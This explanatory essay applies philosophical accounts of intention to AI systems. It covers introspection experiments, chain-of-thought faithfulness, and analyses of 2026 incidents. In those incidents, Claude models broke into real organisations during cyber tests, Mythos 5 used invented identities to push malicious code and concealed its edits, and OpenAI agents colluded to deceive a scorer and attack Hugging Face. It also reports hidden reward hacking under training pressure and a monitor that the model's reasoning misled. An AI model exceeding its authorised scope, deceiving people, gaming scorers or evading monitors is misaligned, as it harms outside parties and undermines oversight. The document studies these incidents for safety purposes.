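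The thesis also proposes a definition of commitment that might help. An agent is committed to an outcome if, from some point on, its quotient stays high in every state where the outcome is neither almost impossible nor almost certain. This resembles Bratman's idea that an intention settles what one will do. A hurried driver's quotient would probably rise and fall with the pedestrian's position, so the driver would be less likely to count as committed. Cano Córdoba leaves applying the definition to longer runs for future work.

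### The misread speed sign

The method doesn't reveal what the agent believes, which Cano Córdoba and colleagues call an intrinsic limitation. In an example from the thesis, a car's camera mistakes 30 on speed signs for 80. The car is trying to drive as fast as the law allows, so it accelerates to 80 km/h in a 30 zone. The method counts this as evidence that the car intentionally broke the speed limit.

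Cano Córdoba defends this result by arguing that the fault is systematic and the car is as dangerous to other road users as one that speeds on purpose. That is a good reason to take the car off the road, but not to say that it meant to speed. Oedipus didn't intentionally strike his father, even if he would have struck any man who got in his way. If both cars received the speed limit by radio, the one with the bad camera would slow down and the deliberate speeder would not. Engineers need to know which car they have, because the first needs a better camera and the second needs different goals.

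The method also requires an accurate model of the car's surroundings and a policy that gives an action for every state in that model. Someone would first have to translate a neural network into this form, at least for the states that matter. This would be very hard for a language model agent working on the internet, because nobody could list the states it might encounter or say how likely each one was.

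### Questioning the program itself

*'Put the Car on the Stand'* (Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, 2023), by an overlapping team, presents a method that needs no model of the surroundings. An investigator uses the car's log and program to ask what the program did, might have done or would have done.

In their main example, a self-driving car sees another car signalling a right turn. It enters the intersection without having the right of way, the other car goes straight on, and they crash. The first car may have been reasonable, merely impatient, or "pathological", meaning that it looked for chances to crash without obviously breaking traffic laws. Asking for an explanation might not help, because the reasonable and the pathological car could both answer that going ahead would probably not cause a crash and would bring them closer to their goal. Judson and colleagues suggest two other questions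 that would tell the three apart:

| Car | Might it have stayed put if the other car had signalled differently? | If it had arrived first and the other car wasn't signalling a turn, would it have waited? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | Yes | No |
| Impatient | No | No |
| Pathological | No | Yes |

Waiting after arriving first would be suspicious because it could lure the other car into the intersection.

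To answer such questions, their tool turns the relevant parts of the program into a logical formula. A second program, called a solver, then either finds inputs that make the formula true or proves that there are none. For example, a very simple program might have the rule "go if the other car signals right or is more than 20 metres away", and the log might record "right, 8 metres". If an investigator asks whether the car might have waited at 8 metres, the solver finds that it would have if the signal had been "left". If the investigator asks whether the car would always have gone with the signal at "right", the solver proves that it would at every distance, whereas an ordinary test drive checks only one distance at a time.

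Judson and colleagues tried this on three simulated cars they had trained with different rewards. The standard car lost points for crashing, the impatient car gained points for speed, and the pathological car gained points for crashing. The solver proved that the impatient and pathological cars would have gone ahead whatever the other car signalled, and found a signal that would have made the standard car wait. When the researchers also let the other car's position vary, the impatient car still always went, but the pathological car sometimes waited. Most answers took less than 20 seconds, but the questions about a range of positions took two to five minutes. The tool worked only on programs without randomness, and it couldn't yet handle deep neural networks.

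Because the method examines the whole program, it can also uncover some mistaken beliefs. The researchers applied it to a program that estimates health risks from body mass index. The program was written for kilograms and metres but received pounds and inches, so it calculated an index far too low and classed a patient as low risk. The solver confirmed that some weight would have produced a high-risk result. But for someone 70 inches tall, the program would calculate an index of 30 only at a weight of 147,000 pounds, a figure that would quickly lead an investigator to the error.

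### "What if?" and "Why?"

These questions can partly replace Anscombe's "Why?" They can reveal an order of means and ends, as when a car waits in a way that would draw another car into its path. The log can also support something like the answer "I was not aware I was doing that" if it shows that the car had registered a right-turn signal. But the solver's output shows only that the car would wait, and the investigator has to add "in order to cause a crash", just as an observer has to say why Anscombe's cat is crouching.

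Judson and colleagues accept this. They point out that courts can't replay a person's thoughts either, and have to reconstruct a purpose from the facts. In a later paper on the tool, Judson et al. (2024) also leave it to people to judge the "why" of a decision, and say that this judgement can then justify holding an owner or operator responsible. Such an explanation may be enough for a court, but it isn't practical knowledge, because the car has no part in producing it.

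Ashton and Franklin argue that a model-free policy couldn't explain itself because it has no model of the world. They borrow a comparison from Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI. Someone can learn to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with stacked discs, by responding to how the discs look. That person may be unable to explain the solution without the puzzle in front of them. Judson and colleagues' cars learned by a model-free method, so an investigator has to look at the traffic, not only the policy, to learn what waiting achieves.

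A simpler explanation may be that the pathological car learned to wait because waiting itself was rewarded, as the key-collecting agent learned to value keys. The car earned 500 points for a crash, but it also earned 10 points for each step it stayed put at an empty intersection while other cars were waiting to enter. The solver would give the same answer whether the car waited for the 10-point rewards or in order to crash. An investigator could ask whether the car would still wait if a barrier made a crash impossible, but only if the program had an input that registered the barrier.

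## The planted word: whether a language model knows what it meant to do

An investigator can ask a language model what it meant to do, which was not possible with the self-driving cars. But the model may give a sensible answer without knowing anything about itself. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested for self-knowledge by writing part of a model's answer for it.

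Lindsey tested Claude models, which the AI company Anthropic develops. He asked a model to say what word came to mind as it read a sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall." Before the model could answer, he wrote in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as its reply. He then asked whether the model had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. The models typically called it an accident, which was correct.

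A model could work this out by reading the conversation, since "bread" has nothing to do with paintings. To test whether it also relied on its own earlier activity, Lindsey recorded the activity inside the model just before it answered a request to talk about bread, and subtracted its average activity for 100 other words. Lindsey then added the result, a pattern of numbers that roughly represented "bread", to the model's activity on the sentence about the painting, before the planted word. With this pattern added, Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two most capable models in the study, tended to say that it had meant the word. It also explained why bread had come to mind, although in one example it found its own explanation so odd that it backed down.

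### Ruling out simpler explanations

Lindsey repeated this with 50 random pairs of sentences and words and had another model judge the answers. To test whether any interference makes a model more agreeable, Lindsey added the pattern for an unrelated word in some trials. The matching word reduced the denials by more. To test whether the "bread" pattern reduces denials just by being active while the model answers, Lindsey added it only at the question, after the planted word, and the effect did not appear. Lindsey also checked whether the model could still copy out the sentence, in case the pattern had overwritten it.

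Of the nine standard Claude models in the study, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 showed the largest effect, and many of the others showed a smaller one. These comparisons somewhat overstate the effect, because they use the strength and location of the added pattern that worked best for each model. Lindsey stresses that this kind of self-knowledge was unreliable in these models. Newer models have since replaced all of them.

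The pattern may still have changed what the model associated with the sentence, even though the wording stayed the same. A model that had lost its plan and worked out again what it would have said might then produce "bread" as a natural answer. Lindsey recognises a spectrum between working out the answer again and remembering it, and the experiment doesn't show exactly where the models fall on it.

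### Other models and other tests

G. and Lindsey ran a related experiment on Meta's open model Llama-3.1-70B in *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026). They asked the model to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, and then to report whether someone else had written the start of its answer. When the model had chosen freely, it correctly said no. Then, after the model had finished its answer, the researchers replaced its stored activity for the question with activity from a different question, which asked it to describe haggis. The answer stayed the same, but the model now reported that someone had tampered with the answer. The swap had this effect for all eight topics they tried, though not at every point where they made it.

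This also worked in reverse. When the researchers began answers on five topics with "Haggis is", the model gave a probability of between 0.56 and 0.99 that someone else had written the opening. When they swapped in the activity from the haggis question, the probability fell below 0.01 for four topics and to 0.16 for the fifth.

G. and Lindsey conclude that the model stores an intention while reading the question and compares it with the answer when someone asks whether it meant that answer. That may be right, but the activity they swapped in must also have carried information about what the user wanted. If the model represents the request as one for haggis, an answer about pizza is good evidence of tampering, even if the model never stored a plan.

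Independent researchers have mostly repeated a different test of Lindsey's. Lindsey told a model that a "thought" might be added to its activity and asked whether it noticed one. At the best settings, Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed the thought and named it correctly about 20% of the time, and almost never reported one that wasn't there. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models could also tell that something was wrong, but often made up what the thought was about. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, raised a Qwen model's detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9% by showing it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. False alarms rose by only 0.6%. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, the ability comes from the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

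Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that this test shows introspection. An added thought puts a model in an unusual state, and the model could pass by noticing this without knowing that anyone has altered its activity. They therefore added trials in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported these as tampering too, even when instructed to distinguish tampering from the effect of the prompt.

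This criticism is weaker against the planted-word experiment, because an unrelated pattern also puts the model in an unusual state but didn't have the same effect as the matching one. But Singh and colleagues also require that a model represent facts *about* its own states, not just have states that affect its answers. A simple comparison between the word the model had expected and the word that appeared could produce "I meant that" without the model representing that it had a plan. Lindsey suggests a similar mechanism and accepts that the experiments don't directly demonstrate anything more.

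### A shopping list or a receipt

A language model could have practical knowledge, in Anscombe's sense, only if it knew more about its own actions than an outsider could learn from the transcript. The planted-word experiment is good evidence that some models do. The conversation up to the question was the same with and without the added pattern, so an outsider reading it would have had no reason to change their mind about "bread", but the model changed its answer. Singh and colleagues found that other supposed evidence of introspection does not show this kind of knowledge, because simple programs that saw only the model's input did as well as the model.

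This can reasonably be called practical knowledge. In the rhyming experiment, activity representing "rabbit" led Claude to write a line that ended in "rabbit". If a model later uses the same kind of activity to say whether it meant a word, its knowledge comes from the plan that produced the word, not from a guess based on its output. When the word differs from the plan, the model says the word was an accident. Similarly, when Anscombe's shopper finds margarine in his basket instead of the butter on his list, he takes the mistake to be in what he bought, not in the list.

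However, the model answers only after the event, by comparing a stored plan with a finished word. This is like checking an old shopping list against the receipt. The list once guided the shopping, but checking it now is an investigation, like the detective's. The man at the pump, by contrast, knows that he is pumping without comparing anything.

The model can also be wrong about whose plan it was. Lindsey supplied both the thought of bread and the word, and the thought played no part in producing the word. The model accepted the word because the two matched. Norm makes a similar mistake when the Martians move him up the ladder. He takes the movements for his own because they match his intention. But his mistake doesn't show that people on ladders normally lack practical knowledge, so the model's mistake doesn't show that models normally lack it.

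Inner observation seems to describe this experiment better than practical knowledge does, because the question always came after the word. To test for practical knowledge, researchers would have to interrupt a model while it was acting. They could alter an agent's plan halfway through a task, ask what it was doing, and see whether its answer and its next command changed together. If they did, the same state would both guide the action and inform the agent about it.

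Even then, the agent would need to know why it was acting, since Anscombe's question is "Why?" Opus 4.1 did badly at this, because when it claimed to have meant "bread", it gave a reason for a choice it had never made.

### Hints that go unmentioned

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers test whether this reasoning gives the model's actual reasons by slipping a hint into a question. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a version in which a model answers a multiple-choice question, then gets it again with an added sentence saying that a Stanford professor favours a different answer. If the model switches to the professor's answer, the hint evidently caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

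*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments from 2023 and 2025 in which language models frequently followed a hint without mentioning it. How often they mention one depends heavily on the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, 445 logic puzzles with hints. The model acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. One possible reason is that a harmful hint conflicts with the model's own reasoning, which gives the model something to argue against, while a helpful hint does not. A separate experiment found that DeepSeek-R1 and two other reasoning models acknowledged hints much more often than models without reasoning training, but it tested only hints that encouraged agreement with the user.

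A model that credits its answer to a calculation when the professor's opinion decided it seems to be like Davidson's poisoner, who sincerely named the wrong motive. But leaving out a hint doesn't always make the stated reasons false. Suppose a student overhears that the answer to a problem is 12, looks for a proof, and finds one that convinces her. She would not have found it without the tip, but the proof is still her reason for believing the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues similarly that a model's reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A model may also mention a hint that had no effect on its reasoning.

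Changing a model's written reasoning to see whether its answer changes is more informative than only reading the reasoning. *Lie to Me* describes an experiment on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes and reworded it. If the answer stays the same despite such changes, the reasoning probably didn't produce it. Results vary with the task. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer, but models sometimes continue reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. A written plan for a hard task is therefore better evidence of what a model intends than a paragraph justifying an easy choice.

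### What happens when training puts pressure on the reasoning

Training can also change what a model writes about its reasons. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage on this from Google's October 2026 safety report for Gemini 4 Argon. Google analysed a small training run, not part of any product, that had put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. It looked at how often the model engaged in reward hacking, which means finding ways to score well without properly doing the task, and whether the reasoning mentioned it.

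During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the training process could no longer see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning.

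If the 26% is a fair measure of the increase in shortcuts, the model took 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. Much of the drop in telltale words may therefore have come from the model writing less about each shortcut, or describing it differently. Someone monitoring the model by counting those words would have thought the problem was going away.

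The missing words alone are not evidence that the model meant to hide its shortcuts, or that it didn't. Training makes whatever it penalises less likely, and it can remove a phrase from a model's reasoning without giving the model any idea of a reader to deceive. Testing for an intention to conceal would require changing what the model had been told about who reads its reasoning. If it mentioned shortcuts freely when it had good reason to believe that nobody would look, that would be evidence of such an intention.

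### Tendencies nobody told the model about

Other experiments give more support to models' accounts of themselves. Lindsey summarises work by Jan Betley and colleagues, who trained models on examples of a certain kind of choice, such as taking the riskier of two lotteries. When asked how they usually made such choices, the models could describe themselves as risk-seeking, although nobody had told them they were.

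Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, to give different weights to different features when making choices. In an invented example, a model choosing a flat might give a lot of weight to light, a little to size and none to the view. The researchers generated the weights at random, so the models couldn't have guessed them from what people usually prefer. The models reported their weights accurately without seeing their own choices, and further training made the reports more accurate.

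This is almost the opposite of the hint experiments. The weights did determine the choices, so a model that named light as its main reason for picking a flat would have been right. But as Singh and colleagues point out, Plunkett's team accepts that the models may have been reporting stored facts about themselves rather than observing their decisions as they made them. A man who knows he is stingy can say why he probably left a small tip, much as his friends could, but he may be wrong if he had run out of cash that evening.

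Knowing about a tendency is also not practical knowledge, because it isn't knowledge of what one is doing now. Being able to describe a tendency doesn't make it an intention either. A person can know that she interrupts people without ever meaning to.

Betley's result still has a practical use, because an investigator can ask a model what it is disposed to do and sometimes learn something that is not in the transcript. The investigator then needs to check the answer against the model's behaviour. The answer is less useful for explaining a single action, since the general tendency it describes may have had nothing to do with that action.

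### People make up reasons too

Psychologists have found that people also often invent explanations for their own behaviour, called confabulations. Singh and colleagues cite a 1977 paper by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson for this. People who confabulate usually believe their explanations, yet we don't conclude that they have no intentions.

The shopper with a crush on the egg farmer is wrong about why they went to the stall, but they went intentionally and they know they are buying eggs. So a model's giving a false reason for an answer isn't enough to show that it didn't choose the answer intentionally. People would also fail a test that required perfectly accurate reasons.

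But the comparison only removes an objection. We have plenty of evidence of the shopper's intentions apart from their explanation. They walked to the stall, took out their money and would have turned back if they had heard that the eggs were sold out. We also know a lot about what people are like. With a language model, the fluent explanation is sometimes most of the evidence we have.

There is also a limit to how much error the comparison with people can excuse. People are often wrong about what influenced them, but they are usually right about simpler things, such as that they went upstairs to fetch a camera. These everyday answers make "Why?" a useful question. If someone's answers had no connection with what they went on to do, we would stop treating them as reasons, however sincere they sounded. Models' answers don't seem to be that unreliable, since Plunkett's models reported their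 weights accurately. But their reliability varies so much between kinds of question that accuracy in one experiment is little reason to trust an explanation given in another.

To work out why a model took a shortcut, its behaviour would be a better starting point than its explanation. If it stops taking the shortcut when doing so no longer improves its score, it was probably taking it for the score, whatever reason it wrote at the time.

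## Real companies taken for a simulation: the Claude incidents of 2026

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. Each test was a "capture the flag" exercise, in which a model must break into a made-up company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. According to the prompts, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but they could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the tests.

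Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review of 141,006 test runs that uncovered three of these incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, added a fourth from January. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

| Model | Runs | What it did to real systems | What it took them to be |
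|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Took over an outside machine, changed its settings and read one person's personal information | Part of the exercise |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Downloaded a company's user records and, in the worst run, deleted an account | A real company taking part in the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security firm's database | A simulation |
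| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into one organisation's systems | A copy of the internet, until it recognised a real company |

Each run lasted between 10 and 34 hours. The models worked without the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks, and the prompts didn't specify which systems were off limits.

### What the models didn't know

Oedipus intentionally struck a man without knowing it was his father, so he didn't intentionally strike his father. Similarly, a model could intentionally attack the target of an exercise without intentionally attacking a real company. Anthropic relied on this kind of excuse in its July account, which said the models believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems were simulated. It called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which models don't behave as intended.

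The excuse doesn't fit Opus 4.7, which wrote in its reasoning that the company's website and users were real. It intentionally attacked a real company, but it may not have intentionally attacked one without permission. The made-up company had nearly the same name as the real one, and Opus 4.7 assumed that the real site was part of the exercise.

Anthropic tested this by changing some of the evidence in the transcript and restarting the model from that point. With the evidence unchanged, Opus 4.7 took action against the company in about 69% of replays. A record showing that the business had existed for years barely changed the rate (67%). A notice that access was not permitted cut it to 23%, and in almost all of those replays the model only read pages or data. A note from the operator forbidding access cut it to zero. The model's behaviour depended on whether it had permission rather than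 whether the company was real, which is good evidence that its mistake about permission was genuine.

Mythos 5 meant its package for a user in the exercise and didn't know that the security firm existed, so it got code onto the firm's machine by accident, much as someone turning on a light might unknowingly alert a burglar. But it then deliberately used the login details that the machine had leaked. Its only excuse for doing so is that it took the firm for a fictional part of the exercise.

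### The wrong suitcase

Suppose a traveller takes a stranger's suitcase from an airport carousel. If it looks just like hers and the label has her name on it, she has made an honest mistake. If she doesn't check the label, though a careful person would, she is negligent. If she realises the suitcase may not be hers and takes it anyway, she is reckless. If she suspects it isn't hers and avoids reading the label so that she can say she didn't know, she is wilfully blind, and the law often treats wilful blindness much like knowledge.

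These differences depend largely on what the traveller had in mind at the time, which is hard to establish for a model.

The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It then tried eight times to abandon the task, but a fault in Anthropic's set-up stopped the command from working. In 87% of the reasoning passages Anthropic examined, it treated the systems it was attacking as part of the exercise, and it never asked whether it had permission. Its conduct was mostly negligent, but in three passages it raised the possibility that the machines belonged to someone else, and carrying on after such a doubt is closer to recklessness. Its attempts to abandon the task count in its favour.

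Opus 4.7 was negligent about permission because it could have checked at any time whether it had any, but almost never did. Its reasoning mentioned ownership or permission in only 1.5% of replays. When researchers asked whether it had permission, it said yes 75% of the time. But when they asked who had granted it and whether it covered a real company's system, the model always acknowledged that it had none.

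After its target shut down automatically, the internal model tested whether the internet it could reach was real and wrongly concluded that it was a sealed copy. Another instance of the model, shown the same evidence one piece at a time, took 66% of it as pointing to the real internet, compared with only 31% for the original.

The internal model stopped when it later recognised a real company's name, and in July Anthropic treated this as an encouraging sign. But when researchers replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. In the other replays, it had probably failed to conclude that the company was real, rather than knowingly attacking it, because it stopped every time the researchers started its reasoning with a statement that the company was real. In another test, the instructions let the model abandon an impossible task without penalty, and it always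 did so within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. Negligence fits this incident better than recklessness.

### What Mythos 5 noticed

Mythos 5 is harder to excuse. Early in its run, it wrote that a website's defences smelled like "the REAL internet". In its next passage of reasoning, it noted that publishing the package on the real internet would be an actual attack and "NOT okay", then decided that it was probably in a simulation. One of its reasons was that the computers gave the year as 2026. That was the correct year, but Mythos 5 took it as a sign of staging. When security scanners later installed the package, Mythos 5 took them for scripted actors.

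Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence on its own, and they judged 79% of it to be a sign of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly drew that conclusion after only about 1 in 100 of its actions. Part of this gap is reasonable, because the prompt had ruled out internet access, which gave Mythos 5 a reason to discount the evidence that the copies, without the earlier context, did not have.

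Other results are harder to explain in this way. Researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. In about 88% of its answers shortly after it had settled on its plan, it said they might. By the time it published the package, it almost never did. It was also about twice as likely to admit possible harm when the question came as a note that operators wouldn't read (27% against 13%). When it admitted some risk and researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or cut back only 7%.

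The most telling experiment changed the evidence just before the model committed to publishing. When there were stronger signs that the target was real, the model wrote that it might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. It still went ahead about 45% of the time, as before. This is good evidence of recklessness, because the model registered the risk and went ahead anyway.

Mythos 5 did stop when the output included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet. After that, it never used its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish the package. An agent that wanted to harm real systems would have had no reason to change course. So the harm seems to have been a risk Mythos 5 accepted, not its aim or a means to its aim.

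Mythos 5 would be wilfully blind if it had avoided finding out whether the internet was real in order not to know. It never systematically tested this, which Anthropic calls negligent, and on five occasions it noted that its next step would work either way, though none of those steps was harmful. Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. For 44 of the 234 actions in which Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, the translation suggested that the environment was real. These tools can produce false translations, and Anthropic treats their results as weak evidence. Anthropic found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading. Wilful blindness is possible, but the published evidence doesn't establish it.

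### Motive or habit

According to TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* (2026), Anthropic first described the models' handling of the evidence as "motivated reasoning". Its September assessment used the term "biased reasoning" instead, which assumes less. Biased reasoning requires only that a model have beliefs, or something like them, that depart from the evidence in one direction. Motivated reasoning also requires that something the model wants distort those beliefs.

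Neither term implies that the model intends to fool itself. A father who can't believe his son is a thief hasn't decided to ignore the evidence. His love affects what he believes, but it isn't his reason for believing it. Wilful blindness, by contrast, is something a person does on purpose.

Mythos 5 may not have had a motive of this kind. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, and Anthropic suggests that this may incline its models to assume a simulation whenever they are unsure. The models also tend to continue whatever they are doing. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope, it stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% if the reminder came three turns earlier. That looks more like the rats' habitual lever-pressing than like wishful thinking.

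Researchers could try to separate motive from habit by giving the model a task it could complete only if its surroundings were real. A model that believes whatever helps it finish would then tend to conclude that they were real, while a model that habitually assumes simulations would still tend to conclude that they were simulated.

Anthropic's other term is "recklessness", meaning a tendency to keep trying to solve a task even when this could lead to harm. This definition assumes that the model has a goal, but not that it is aware of the danger, so Anthropic can call Opus 4.7 reckless even though the model hardly ever considered whether it had permission. Only Mythos 5 is clearly reckless in the stricter sense illustrated by the suitcase.

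Anthropic concluded overall that the models were misaligned but kept to their assigned tasks and never tried to conceal what they had done. Even so, one of its monitors would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to judge that nothing real was at stake. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when given the model's reasoning and about 50% without it. The reasoning hid the attack as effectively as a lie would have, but there is no evidence that the model wrote it for that purpose.

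### The developer's own verdict

Anthropic was judging its own product and had an obvious interest in the result. It also relied heavily on AI models to classify the transcripts and couldn't check all of their work by hand. But its September assessment was harsher than its July one. Anthropic admitted that it had been wrong to make strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said, and that it had been a mistake to leave out of Mythos 5's training some exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. It also published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could check its analysis.

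By September, Anthropic had signed an agreement with METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, to investigate all four incidents. The agreement initially ran for eight weeks and gave METR access to transcripts and to employees, who could share confidential information. A British test that deliberately allowed internet access provides another outside check on Mythos 5.

### When the internet was meant to be open

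In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran a security exercise 122 times on seven models. Its *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took on the live internet in ten of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 included unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

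In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer whose approval it needed. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of resulting harm.

Here the prompt had not ruled out internet access. Mythos 5 still called the maintainer a "persona" belonging to the exercise, but that was its own inference. AISI accepts part of the blame because it hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the model to think that it couldn't solve the task within the rules. But AISI saw such behaviour even in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed.

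When someone publicly challenged the code, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity, so Anthropic's finding that its models hid nothing doesn't extend to this test either. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the model's behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty". The deception was intentional because it was a means of getting the code approved. It remains uncertain whether the model took the maintainer to be a real person.

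Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. On long tasks, an agent periodically replaces its transcript with a summary. The summaries in this run contained words such as "persona" and "sim", so the model could inherit its own earlier mistake from them. The researchers therefore made the wording neutral, added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was real and had nothing to do with the test, and let the model continue in a simulated environment.

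When asked after about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. In Anthropic's experiment, a single clear statement had stopped it. The results may differ because Anthropic put the statement in the latest output, while AISI put its information in a summary, which the model's later activity could outweigh.

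The gap between the model's answers and its actions doesn't by itself prove that it knowingly attacked a real person. The researchers asked their questions in separate runs, and a question can draw attention to something an agent busy with a task isn't considering. A negligent traveller would also give the right answer if asked whose name was on the suitcase. Depending on the model, the written reasoning mentioned harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs. The evidence supports recklessness in the runs where Mythos 5 mentioned the danger and attacked anyway. It was at least grossly negligent in the runs where it attacked without mentioning the danger, despite the warnings in its summary.

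Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that Mythos 5 probably engaged in motivated reasoning. They identified 15 kinds of invalid argument about the maintainer, all of which supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. For example, the model often argued that the project's instructions for an AI coding assistant showed that an AI ran the project, although many human programmers use such assistants. But a habit of assuming that situations are simulated would produce equally one-sided mistakes. The investigation was also not fully separate from Anthropic's, since the two teams shared their findings and AISI used Claude Opus 5 to classify the results.

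XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why newer models behave better. In AISI's simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in 0.3%. In its September assessment, Anthropic attributes such improvements largely to better training. In one experiment, a version of Mythos 5 with more of this training averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

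AISI is less sure, because the newer Claude models suspect much more often that researchers are testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test could get the same low score as one that would avoid harming outsiders anyway. Excluding runs where a model mentions a test wouldn't fully solve this, since a model may suspect one without saying so.

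## The Hugging Face break-in: inferring the motive of many agents

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI agents can break into software. Each agent had to exploit one specified weakness in a program to get a secret string of characters, called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access. About 1,200 of them found a way to message each other, and about 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attacking agents ran commands on dozens of the company's servers and copied some private data.

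In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reconstructed what happened from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

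The Claude models in the previous section had often mistaken real systems for part of an exercise, but many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote that the attack was outside their task. In the sample of transcripts that the investigators checked for this, no agent concluded that the attack was allowed. One reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were attacking anyway. The agents therefore broke in intentionally, knowing that they had no permission, but their motive is less obvious.

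### What the agents already had

Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that many agents kept working on the attack days after they had found the right flag. This makes it less likely that they were after the answers, like a student who breaks into a teacher's office before an exam, even though Hugging Face hosted material from tests like this one.

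A false belief about the test stopped the agents from simply handing in the flag. Some had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had got the flag the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have got full marks without attacking anyone.

Many of the agents probably couldn't have gotten the flag in the right way. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of the programs can't be exploited through the specified weakness. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

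Given the false belief, one can write out the agents' reasoning in the form that Anscombe used for the man at the pump:

- The agent wants a passing score.
- The correct flag isn't enough, because the scorer will also check how the agent got it.
- Hugging Face may hold records that reveal how the scorer works.
- So the agent helps to break into Hugging Face.

Without the second step, an agent that already had the flag would have had little reason to attack.

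### Signs of what they were after

Some agents avoided looking at the flag for their own task, and some warned newcomers not to look, because they thought the scorer would disqualify any agent whose transcript showed the flag too early. This is strong evidence that they wanted more than the answers, since an agent that wanted only the answers would have had no reason to avoid the flag.

The messages suggest the same thing. From the evening of July 9 until the attack began, most activity on the board concerned ways to deceive the scorer or tamper with the test. The attack grew out of these projects, because agents hoped the records of other test runs would show how scoring worked.

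For evidence from the agents' written reasoning, the investigators had an AI model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to its task, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Shared computers or login details | 66 |
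| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Restarting the program it had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

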